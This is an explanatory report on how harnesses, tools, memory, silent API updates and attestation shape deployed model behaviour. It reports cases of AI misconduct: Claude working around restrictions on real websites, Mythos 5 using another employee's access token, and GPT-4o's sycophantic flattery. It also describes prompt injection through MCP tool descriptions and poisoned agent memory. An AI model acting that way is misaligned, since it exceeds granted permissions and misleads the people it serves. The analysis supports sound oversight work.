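A document search adds text to a model's input before it answers. An agent may work for hundreds of steps, and at each step its software determines how much of the earlier work the model can still see. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one kind of agent software and 70.3% with another. The gap is a good measure of what agent software contributes, provided nothing else important differed between the runs.

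### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that have several levels each and come without instructions. At each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The player must work out what the shapes represent, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as this baseline. Most people would score well below 100%, because the median for a level leaves out everyone who failed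 it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games and keeps a semi-private set for official scores. Results from the two sets aren't interchangeable. With the same agent software, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one.

### What differed between the runs

ARC Prize runs leading models with two kinds of agent software, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model writes notes as it plays and selects which ones the software carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too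 long.

The runs could also have differed in reasoning effort, the setting whose default Anthropic lowered in Claude Code. Faisal doesn't give the effort levels behind GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the 100% without naming the harness. But ARC Prize published a full breakdown for the previous version in September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These are the scores on the semi-private set and the cost of each run:

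| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 points |

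A larger reasoning budget can't explain the gap. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, GPT-6 Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, and they used 49% fewer tokens across the games the model solved in both setups.

The widely quoted scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from two different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between the standard harness and the adapter is 36 to 81 points, depending on the level. Across effort levels, scores ranged over 45 points in the standard harness but only three in the adapter. The effect of one component therefore depended on the setting of another, as in the invented example of two prompts and two sets of weights. In the standard harness, the model scored twice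 as high with no effort as it did at low effort, so something besides effort must have affected those runs. Still, a gap of at least 36 points at all six levels is too large and consistent to attribute to chance.

The handling of memory is therefore by far the most likely cause for GPT-6 Astra, and probably for GPT-6.2 Astra too. ARC Prize's comparison can't separate the effects of preserved reasoning and compaction, because the adapter introduced both together. It also assumes that OpenAI served the same weights under the same name in both sets of runs.

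### Why the model needed its earlier reasoning

OpenAI had already investigated the problem in July. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

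OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about one-sixth as many output tokens. Their version capped the history at 175,000 tokens rather than characters, but they say the two limits are similar because most of the text is game grids, in which each character is about one token.

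The fault resembles the bug that made Claude Code forgetful in March 2026, except that ARC Prize chose its design deliberately. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize told OpenAI that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI objects that customers use the model with those settings on. Both positions are reasonable, because one concerns fair comparison between models and the other concerns the model as customers use it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

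OpenAI also says it trains its models with their reasoning retained. The standard harness therefore tests them in a condition they weren't trained for, which may partly explain why they do so badly in it. A lineage record could help if its description of the last training stage included the agent software the developer used. A customer could then check whether a product's software worked the same way.

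Preserved reasoning prevents OpenAI's customers from keeping a complete log of the model's input. The customer's software sends the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI adds the reasoning from that response back into the input. The customer never sees this reasoning, so only OpenAI could record it or publish a commitment to it.

### The harness can change which model wins

Other companies' models also score higher with their own adapters. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard harness, and ARC Prize's results page lists it at 97.72%. The page doesn't label the second score, but according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, every result comes from one of the two harnesses, so the 97.72% must come from the adapter.

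| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness and loses by two in the adapter. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three models is 31 points in the standard harness and less than three in the adapter. Part of that narrowing is a ceiling effect, because no model can score above 100%. A harder test might separate the models again, so these scores don't show that the weights stop mattering once the software is good enough.

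The same is true of weaker models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, but 81.7% on the previous test in the series, which uses puzzles instead of games.

### Software written for the test

Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues, does much more than preserve a model's memory. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% in the official harness.

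Some of that 82-point difference comes from the scoring procedure. Schema ran each game at the second-highest effort level, reran any game that scored below 80 at the highest level, and kept the better result, so a rerun could raise a score but not lower it. The designers also built Schema for ARC-AGI-3, and anyone can play the public games.

The Decoder describes earlier tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This was why ARC Prize kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard. It wanted to measure the model's ability separately from the skill of whoever wrote the harness. The distinction hardly matters to a customer, who gets both the model and the harness, but a score earned with one harness on one kind of task is poor evidence about any other combination.

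Frieder's system, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition with an open model running offline on one graphics card. It combined agent software with a compressed model, faster serving code and, in some entries, further training. Frieder credits the result to all of these together and is sceptical of single explanations.

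### When the model makes its own tools

Schema's programs are tools the model builds for itself. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra build such tools repeatedly in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code in an isolated environment. In a maze game with guards and patrols, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the patrols' movements, and check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

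At the start of the game, a list of this agent's tools might have had a single entry, the ability to run code, because the maze solver didn't exist yet. An operator can commit in advance to the sandbox and its programming libraries, but can log the model's programs only as the model writes them.

### Connecting tools through the Model Context Protocol

Most commercial agents also use tools that other people provide, such as a calendar, a payment system or a company's customer database. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a standard way to connect agents to these tools, and OpenAI, Google and many other companies have since adopted it. The program that offers the tools, called a server, may run on the user's computer, or another company may run it on the internet.

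A connection works like this:

1. The agent software asks the server which tools it has.
2. The server returns a list. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which specifies what information the tool needs and in what format.
3. The agent software puts some or all of these entries into the model's input, together with the system prompt and the user's message.
4. If the model outputs a request to use a tool, the software checks whether it's allowed and passes it to the server.
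5. The server does the work and returns a result, which goes into the model's input.

The third step makes a tool's description part of the prompt. Suppose an airline's assistant has a refund tool described as "use only after the customer has confirmed the amount". If the tool's provider deletes that instruction, the assistant may start issuing refunds earlier in the conversation, although nobody at the airline has edited anything. Descriptions from different servers also appear in the same input, so a malicious one can affect how the model uses another server's tool.

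The airline could publish a hash of the tool list, and its software could refuse to run if the list no longer matched. This would catch the deleted words as well as any new tool. Checking for new tools matters because an MCP server can announce changes to its list in the middle of a session.

The hash can't guarantee that the fifth step stays the same. Suppose a payment company offers a tool called refund_status, described as looking up the progress of a refund. The company could later change its own code so that each lookup also closes the customer's complaint. The tool's name, description and schema would stay the same, and so would the hash. The server could also start adding a sentence to the result that recommends vouchers over cash, and that sentence would go straight into the model's input.

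How much a commitment can specify about a tool depends on where the tool's code runs and what it relies on. For a calculator on the airline's own server, a hash of the program specifies nearly everything. A local program that queries a live database also needs a record of the data. For a remote service, such as the payment company's, the airline can record the address, the tool list and any version number the provider announces, then log every request and response. The log would show what the service did, but only afterward. To know in advance, the airline would need evidence from the payment company about its system, which may also call other services.

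### Permissions, and Anthropic's October report

Tools also determine how much harm a mistake can do. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and in the company's own work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

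The suspension did not change the weights. The model will presumably still tend to work around restrictions in a test without internet access, but its attempts can no longer reach a real website. The same weights can therefore produce a bad line in a test log or a false entry in someone else's records, depending on a network setting.

Internet access was only part of the problem, though. A model that stopped when it met a restriction would have caused far less trouble with the same connection. Suspending access may also make tests less realistic, because customers do give agents the internet and a simulated web may not provoke the same behaviour. Anthropic's suspension applied to its evaluations, so it did not by itself restrict customers' agents.

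Some permissions are only requests to the model, such as a line in the system prompt telling it to ask before spending money. Others hold whatever the model outputs, such as a firewall or an account that can read files but not change them. Whether the model follows a request depends heavily on its weights. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% for alignment on a benchmark called GDPx, four times the previous best. It attributed much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked for permission before acting. Mowshowitz is unpersuaded, and describes the model as prone to going beyond what users asked for. Even if the model does tend to ask first, that is a much weaker safeguard than giving it an account that can't make payments.

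A hash of the permissions file has the same weakness as a hash of the tool list. The file might name the account the agent uses on a code-hosting site, but an administrator there can give that account access to fifty more projects without changing the file. The file may also omit access that the agent can find for itself. When Mythos 5 took another employee's access token to submit code, it used a permission that nobody had assigned to it. A useful record would need to include each account's rights at the time and any passwords or tokens the agent could reach.

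### Persistent memory

An agent can also change its own later behaviour by saving notes. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent in Frieder's system tested ideas about a game's rules in short bursts of actions. It saved the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any scripts worth using again. It could still read these files after the conversation had outgrown the model's context window. The agents learned each game this way, and the model's weights were not trained on the test games.

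Commercial assistants use memory to keep a customer's preferences or the state of a long project. If M(t) is the memory before session t and s(t) is everything that happens in the session, then

M(t+1) = U[ M(t), s(t) ]

where U is the process that decides what to add, change or delete. The equation has the same form as the training chain, with memory in place of weights and a session in place of training data. So memory has a lineage too, and the weight-lineage record contains none of it.

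An operator could publish a commitment to the memory at launch, but it would be out of date as soon as the agent saved its first note. Proving each update is also much harder than proving a training step that follows a declared formula, because U usually includes a run of the model, with random sampling and whatever text arrived from users and tools. Committing to each new version of the memory and logging the session that produced it is more practical. Frieder's servers recorded the exact tokens of each run and the probabilities behind the model's choices for later training, and an auditor would want much the same data.

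Each customer's assistant may have a different memory, so two assistants with the same weights, prompt and tools can behave differently on the same day. The notes in memory are often private, so salted commitments are necessary. If a web page tricks an agent into saving a false instruction, the instruction will return to the model's input in later sessions and can do harm even after the page is gone.

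Memory can also outlast the weights. One of Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 entries switched to a retrained set of weights six hours into a nine-hour run. Companies do something similar over longer periods when they upgrade the model behind an assistant and keep each customer's saved notes. The new model then starts with text that the old one wrote, and the new model's lineage record has no entry for that text.

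## Monitoring API endpoints for changes under an unchanged model name

Customers often keep using the same name for a product after the company upgrades the model behind it. A program that uses a model through an API sends its requests to an endpoint, an address at which one provider offers one named model. The provider can replace the model at that address without the customer changing any code.

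### Aliases and snapshots

An alias is a model name that the provider can point at new versions. A snapshot identifier is meant to name one fixed version, and it often includes a date. For example, gpt-5 is an alias and gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a snapshot identifier.

The Chinese company DeepSeek offered an alias called deepseek-chat. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases under that name over about nineteen months.

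| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | Days until the next model |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 |

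In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias at V4-Flash and announced that it would discontinue the name in July. The log gives a version and a date for each of these updates, so none of them were silent. But a customer who never read the log could have sent the same request throughout and missed them all.

The alias also selected whether the model used thinking mode. From August 2025, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner were the same model with thinking mode off and on, respectively, so both names could share one lineage record. Covering a single name over its lifetime, however, required at least eleven records, including the one for V4-Flash.

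A model name can include a version number and still not identify a fixed snapshot. The name deepseek-v4-flash referred to a preview model in April 2026 and to a version with new post-training from the end of July. In September DeepSeek retired that model and temporarily sent requests for the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture.

DeepSeek planned to do the same with deepseek-v4-pro. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reported objections from programmers who had tested their products on V4 Pro. One, who ran education software, said every upgrade changed how closely the model followed safety instructions, so the content needed a new safety review each time. DeepSeek then kept V4 Pro available, citing user demand.

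Aliases let customers get improvements and fixes without doing anything, and they let a provider withdraw a bad version from everyone at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### A new GPT-4o under the old name

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a newly trained version under the same name. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

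OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each major update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, which adjusts a model after its initial training on text. The update it examines combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

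Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a corrective prompt, and the old weights again. During the rollout and the rollback, some users got the old weights while others got the new ones.

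A lineage record would have been more useful here than for Grok's edited prompts in 2025, because the fault came from training. An investigator could have seen that a new training stage had begun and, if the record described the rewards, that one of them was new. But the record would not have included Sunday night's prompt change. Someone who tested ChatGPT on Sunday afternoon and again on Monday morning might have thought OpenAI had already replaced the weights.

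OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

### GPT-5's router

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, one product name covered several models at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. A router chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models take over. This applies to ChatGPT, but developers using the API can call the reasoning models directly.

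OpenAI continuously trains the router on data such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. The router therefore has its own training history, and its lineage record would need a new entry every time OpenAI deployed a retrained version.

The router failed for part of the first day. Willison (2025) quotes a statement that "the autoswitcher broke" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) attributes the statement to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Users would have received worse answers even if the models were exactly as OpenAI trained them. OpenAI also adjusted the rule for choosing a model and promised to make it clearer which one was answering.

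Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Their mistake is understandable, since OpenAI's public descriptions treat routing and safety mechanisms as part of the model, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the company's models.

OpenAI changed the routing again on 11 December 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that ChatGPT stopped automatically sending harder questions from free users and Go subscribers to a reasoning model, and instead used GPT-5.2 Instant by default. OpenAI disclosed the change in its release notes, but it would not have appeared in either model's lineage record.

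### Testing for a change with one token

Outsiders can look for undisclosed changes by sending the same requests repeatedly and comparing the answers. The main problem is cost, because answers vary and a reliable comparison may need thousands of answers. DailyBench ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test. Along with each token, some APIs can return the logarithms of the probabilities the model calculated for the most likely candidates, usually 5 to 20 of them. A probability of 50% has a logarithm of −0.69, and 5% has a logarithm of −3.00. These values give much more information about the model than the output token alone.

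The researchers send the prompt "x" and ask for one token in reply. The prompt doesn't have to relate to the suspected change, because retraining or compressing a model usually alters all its weights and so shifts its probabilities on almost any input.

Log probabilities also fluctuate when nothing has changed. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the mix affects the rounding. Successive requests may also go to different chips. The test therefore compares averages. Suppose a tester collects N responses in each of two periods. If a₁(i) and a₂(i) are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods, the distance between the periods is

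S = (1/n) × [ |a₁(1) − a₂(1)| + … + |a₁(n) − a₂(n)| ]

where n is the number of different tokens that appear in any of the responses. When a token is missing from one response, the tester fills the gap with the lowest log probability in that response, since the true value can't be higher.

In an invented example with three tokens, the averages move from −0.7, −1.5 and −2.9 to −0.9, −1.4 and −2.6. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so S is 0.2.

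A permutation test checks whether an S of 0.2 is more than chance would produce. The tester pools all 2N responses, splits them at random into two groups of N, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. If the endpoint hasn't changed, it makes no difference which period a response came from, so the real S should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.2, the p-value is 0.004, which is strong evidence of a change.

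To measure accuracy, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. The table compares their method with two others. The score can be read as the chance that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The cost is for hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
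| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but low-rank adapters were much harder to detect. In one model, a single adapter step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. An operator might therefore be able to add a lightly trained adapter without being detected.

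### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared 24 consecutive responses with the next 24, and flagged a change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule should produce few false alarms, but it will miss small changes.

The monitoring flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two appeared on both the free and paid versions of a model, so there may have been only 35 separate events. The researchers did not watch every endpoint for the whole period. Their monitoring totals 42.8 years across all endpoints, which gives a rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

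Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. Such models were common in the sample, but that doesn't fully explain the result. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 changes in 11.3 years of combined monitoring, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate. A customer who picks an open model because its weights are public may therefore be getting a less stable service, since the host can compress the weights or change the software that runs them.

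In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some providers about the changes they had detected. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. The detected changes remain unconfirmed, although the thresholds make chance an unlikely explanation for most of them.

The method also needs some cooperation from providers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, only 23% of the working endpoints returned log probabilities. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompt and give it a consistent answer. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test impossible there. There's no evidence that it did this to block monitoring.

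### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents B3IT, a newer method that works without log probabilities. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely output.

A simple case with two tokens shows why a tie is so informative. If the model gives them scores z₁ and z₂, then at temperature T it picks the first with probability

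p = 1 ÷ ( 1 + e^[ −(z₁ − z₂) ÷ T ] )

Suppose T is 0.001 and the scores are equal, so the model picks each token half the time. If a tiny change to the weights raises z₁ by 0.01, the probability of the first token rises to 99.995%. A tester would see both tokens before the change and almost always the first one after it. But if z₁ had started ahead by 1, the model would have picked the first token every time both before and after, and the tester would have seen no difference. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable on ordinary prompts but almost always extremely easy to detect on prompts where the top scores are tied.

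Exact ties ought to be very rare, but computers store the scores with limited precision, and the scores vary slightly between runs. Both effects make ties common enough to find by trial and error:

1. The tester sends many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keeps those that produce more than one answer.
2. The tester sends five of these prompts 50 times each to establish what answers are normal.
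3. At each later check, the tester sends the five prompts three times each and compares the answers with the earlier ones.

B3IT scored 0.90 on altered open models and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best existing method that also used only the text of the answers scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Log-probability tracking costs even less than B3IT where an API supports it.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. Two endpoints were unsuitable because the host hid the model's reasoning, including the first token it produced. Commercial models that hide their reasoning could present the same problem. The trials also mostly used cheap endpoints, so they provide little evidence about how often the most capable models change.

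In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, B3IT found lasting changes on eight, equivalent to 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two studies used different endpoints and rules for counting a change. A public record confirmed one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size.

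### An alarm doesn't identify the cause

In the Together AI case, the host had replaced the weights, but other alarms had different causes. The first study found that the tokens returned by an endpoint hosted by Chutes had changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The likely cause was a change to the tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens and back.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a third alarm, raised by a system that sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, converts the answers to vectors and compares them with an earlier set. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the host Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware provider. Neither is a reason to think that Parasail changed the weights.

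In controlled tests, the same system detected a different model, a newer version of a model, different serving software, compressed weights and a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The temperature change took 18 rounds of testing to trigger an alarm, while the others took one. All five changes produced the same kind of result, a date on which the answers had changed.

Neither of the methods from Chauvin and colleagues tries to identify the cause of a change. They argue that any systematic change can break an application or spoil an experiment, whatever its origin. This is reasonable for a programmer who only needs to know when to rerun tests, but an investigator checking whether a lineage record still applies needs to distinguish new weights from new hardware. Proof from the operator that the weights had not changed would settle that question.

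The lack of an alarm is also limited evidence that a deployed system hasn't changed. A request containing only "x" will rarely trigger a classifier, and sending it straight to an API bypasses the documents and tools a company adds to its own product. The first study found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is good evidence that those API models were fairly stable, but we can infer very little about ChatGPT from it.

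Some endpoints vary so much that there is no stable period to compare with. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored the open model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at several hosts. Nearly every test triggered an alarm at DeepInfra, while none did at Moonshot, which created the model.

### What providers disclose

Customers would need these tests less if providers published enough information. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) used 29 questions on topics including versions, change logs, retirement of old models and safety tests to score nine companies that offer their own models through an API. The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest, with 8 points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 23.

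| What the provider publishes or allows | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| An identifier documented as fixed to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Terms that permit independent benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety tests that name a fixed snapshot available in the API | 1 of 9 |
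| A way for outsiders to match a response to the version tested | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, whereas the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card to indicate which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to a released snapshot. It says in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot, although some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. Even then, a customer has only the provider's label as evidence that the tested version produced a particular answer.

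Chatbots are even harder to trace. None of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using.

One author assigned all the scores. The other checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. The average also depends on how many points each question carries. Cohere has fewer points than OpenAI but a slightly higher percentage, 62.9% against 62.2%, because some questions didn't apply to it. The finding that no provider lets outsiders match a response to a tested version is more reliable than the average, because the researchers searched for counterexamples. A low score is evidence of poor disclosure, not of misconduct.

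Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking. Their concern has some basis, since Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 under such a clause, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing and rules about which changes a provider must disclose.

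### The same model at different hosts

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosting services from their public documentation and APIs, using four questions that apply only to hosts. Replicate had the strongest method of identifying versions. It labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can record the hash and request the same version months later. This shows that fixed identifiers are practical in a commercial service, although customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version the hash identifies.

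Different hosts can serve different versions of a model under the same name. Together AI runs the open model gpt-oss-120b with its weights stored in a compact format called MXFP4, and was the only one of the seven hosts to publish the format it uses. Groq offers the same model without disclosing the format, and a Groq customer can't determine from the original file's lineage record whether Groq has compressed the weights further.

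Unlike OpenAI's own API, Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default. Azure could therefore block a request that OpenAI's API might answer, even when both use the same GPT-5 snapshot with the same lineage record. Retirement dates also differ between services. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

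### When the record covers a snapshot and the user calls an alias

A lineage record describes one set of weights, so it applies to a snapshot. Write R(a, t) for the snapshot that alias a points to at time t, and s for the snapshot in the record. The record describes the weights behind an answer only if

R(a, t) = s

and the server really used s. The training chain establishes neither of these facts.

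Suppose DeepSeek had published a perfect lineage record for V3-0324 on 24 March 2025. A customer who checked it that day and then built a product on the alias deepseek-chat would have had the right record for 150 days. DeepSeek pointed that alias to V3.1 on 21 August and changed it twice more by the end of September. The record for V3-0324 would still have passed every cryptographic check, even though the customer was by then using a model three releases newer. A customer who checked the record for V3.1-Terminus on its release day would have had the right one for a week.

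Across the ten releases, the alias moved every 63 days on average. A company that checked lineage once a year would have relied on an outdated record most of the time, whichever day it chose.

The provider could largely solve this by publishing a signed history of what each alias pointed to and when. Someone investigating a complaint needs to know which model was in use at the time, which a list of current targets wouldn't show. DeepSeek's change log already contains most of this information, though without signatures or exact times.

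Dates alone do not always identify which weights a person was using. OpenAI took two days to roll out the GPT-4o update and about another day to reverse it, so two people using ChatGPT at the same moment could have had different weights. With a router, the choice of weights also depends on the request, and R(a, t) becomes R(a, t, x), where x includes the user's message and how much of their allowance they have left. No published timetable can cover that, so the provider would have to label each response with the snapshot that produced it.

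Customers can avoid part of the problem by calling a snapshot instead of an alias. They will still have to move when the provider retires the snapshot, and they need to check that its name always refers to the same model. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 looked like a specific version, but Together AI later redirected its requests to another model. Returning an error instead would have alerted every customer to the change but also broken their products.

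If the API returns a snapshot identifier with each response, the customer's software can compare it with the identifier in the lineage record and stop if they differ. This would catch an alias that now points to a different snapshot or a request that went to another model, as long as the provider labels its responses correctly.

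## Proof-of-guardrail and other evidence that a component ran

A label on a response is only as reliable as the provider that attaches it. In 2026 researchers built several systems that give customers evidence they can check instead of relying on the label. Proof-of-guardrail uses protected hardware to show that a safety classifier screened an answer, and proofs of inference use cryptography to show which weights produced it.

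### How proof-of-guardrail works

Suppose a developer runs a financial bot on Telegram and advertises that a classifier screens everything the bot writes. Users can't tell whether this is true, and the developer won't publish the bot because its system prompt is a trade secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove that the classifier ran while keeping the bot private. The classifier and the code that applies it are together called a guardrail.

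The system relies on remote attestation, the hardware-signed statement of which program a protected environment has loaded. It works like this:

1. The developer takes a public wrapper program, f, that contains the guardrail and its settings. Everything that enters or leaves the agent passes through f, including tool calls.
2. The protected environment loads f and calculates a hash of it, called the measurement, m.
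3. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent. The environment has already taken the measurement, so m doesn't depend on the agent and reveals nothing about it.
4. When a user sends a message x, f runs the agent, applies the guardrail and produces a response r. It also calculates d = Hash(x, r), and the platform signs a document containing m and d.
5. The user checks the platform's signature, compares m with a hash calculated from f's public source code, and compares d with the hash of the message and response.

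A correct m shows that the environment loaded f. Anyone can read f and confirm that it computes d only after the guardrail has finished running, so a correct d also shows that the guardrail ran for this answer.

### What the tests covered, and the cost

Jin and colleagues built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it on an Amazon server with a protected environment called a Nitro Enclave. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to write the answers and tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion weights that looks for unsafe content, and Loki, a program that checks factual claims against the web.

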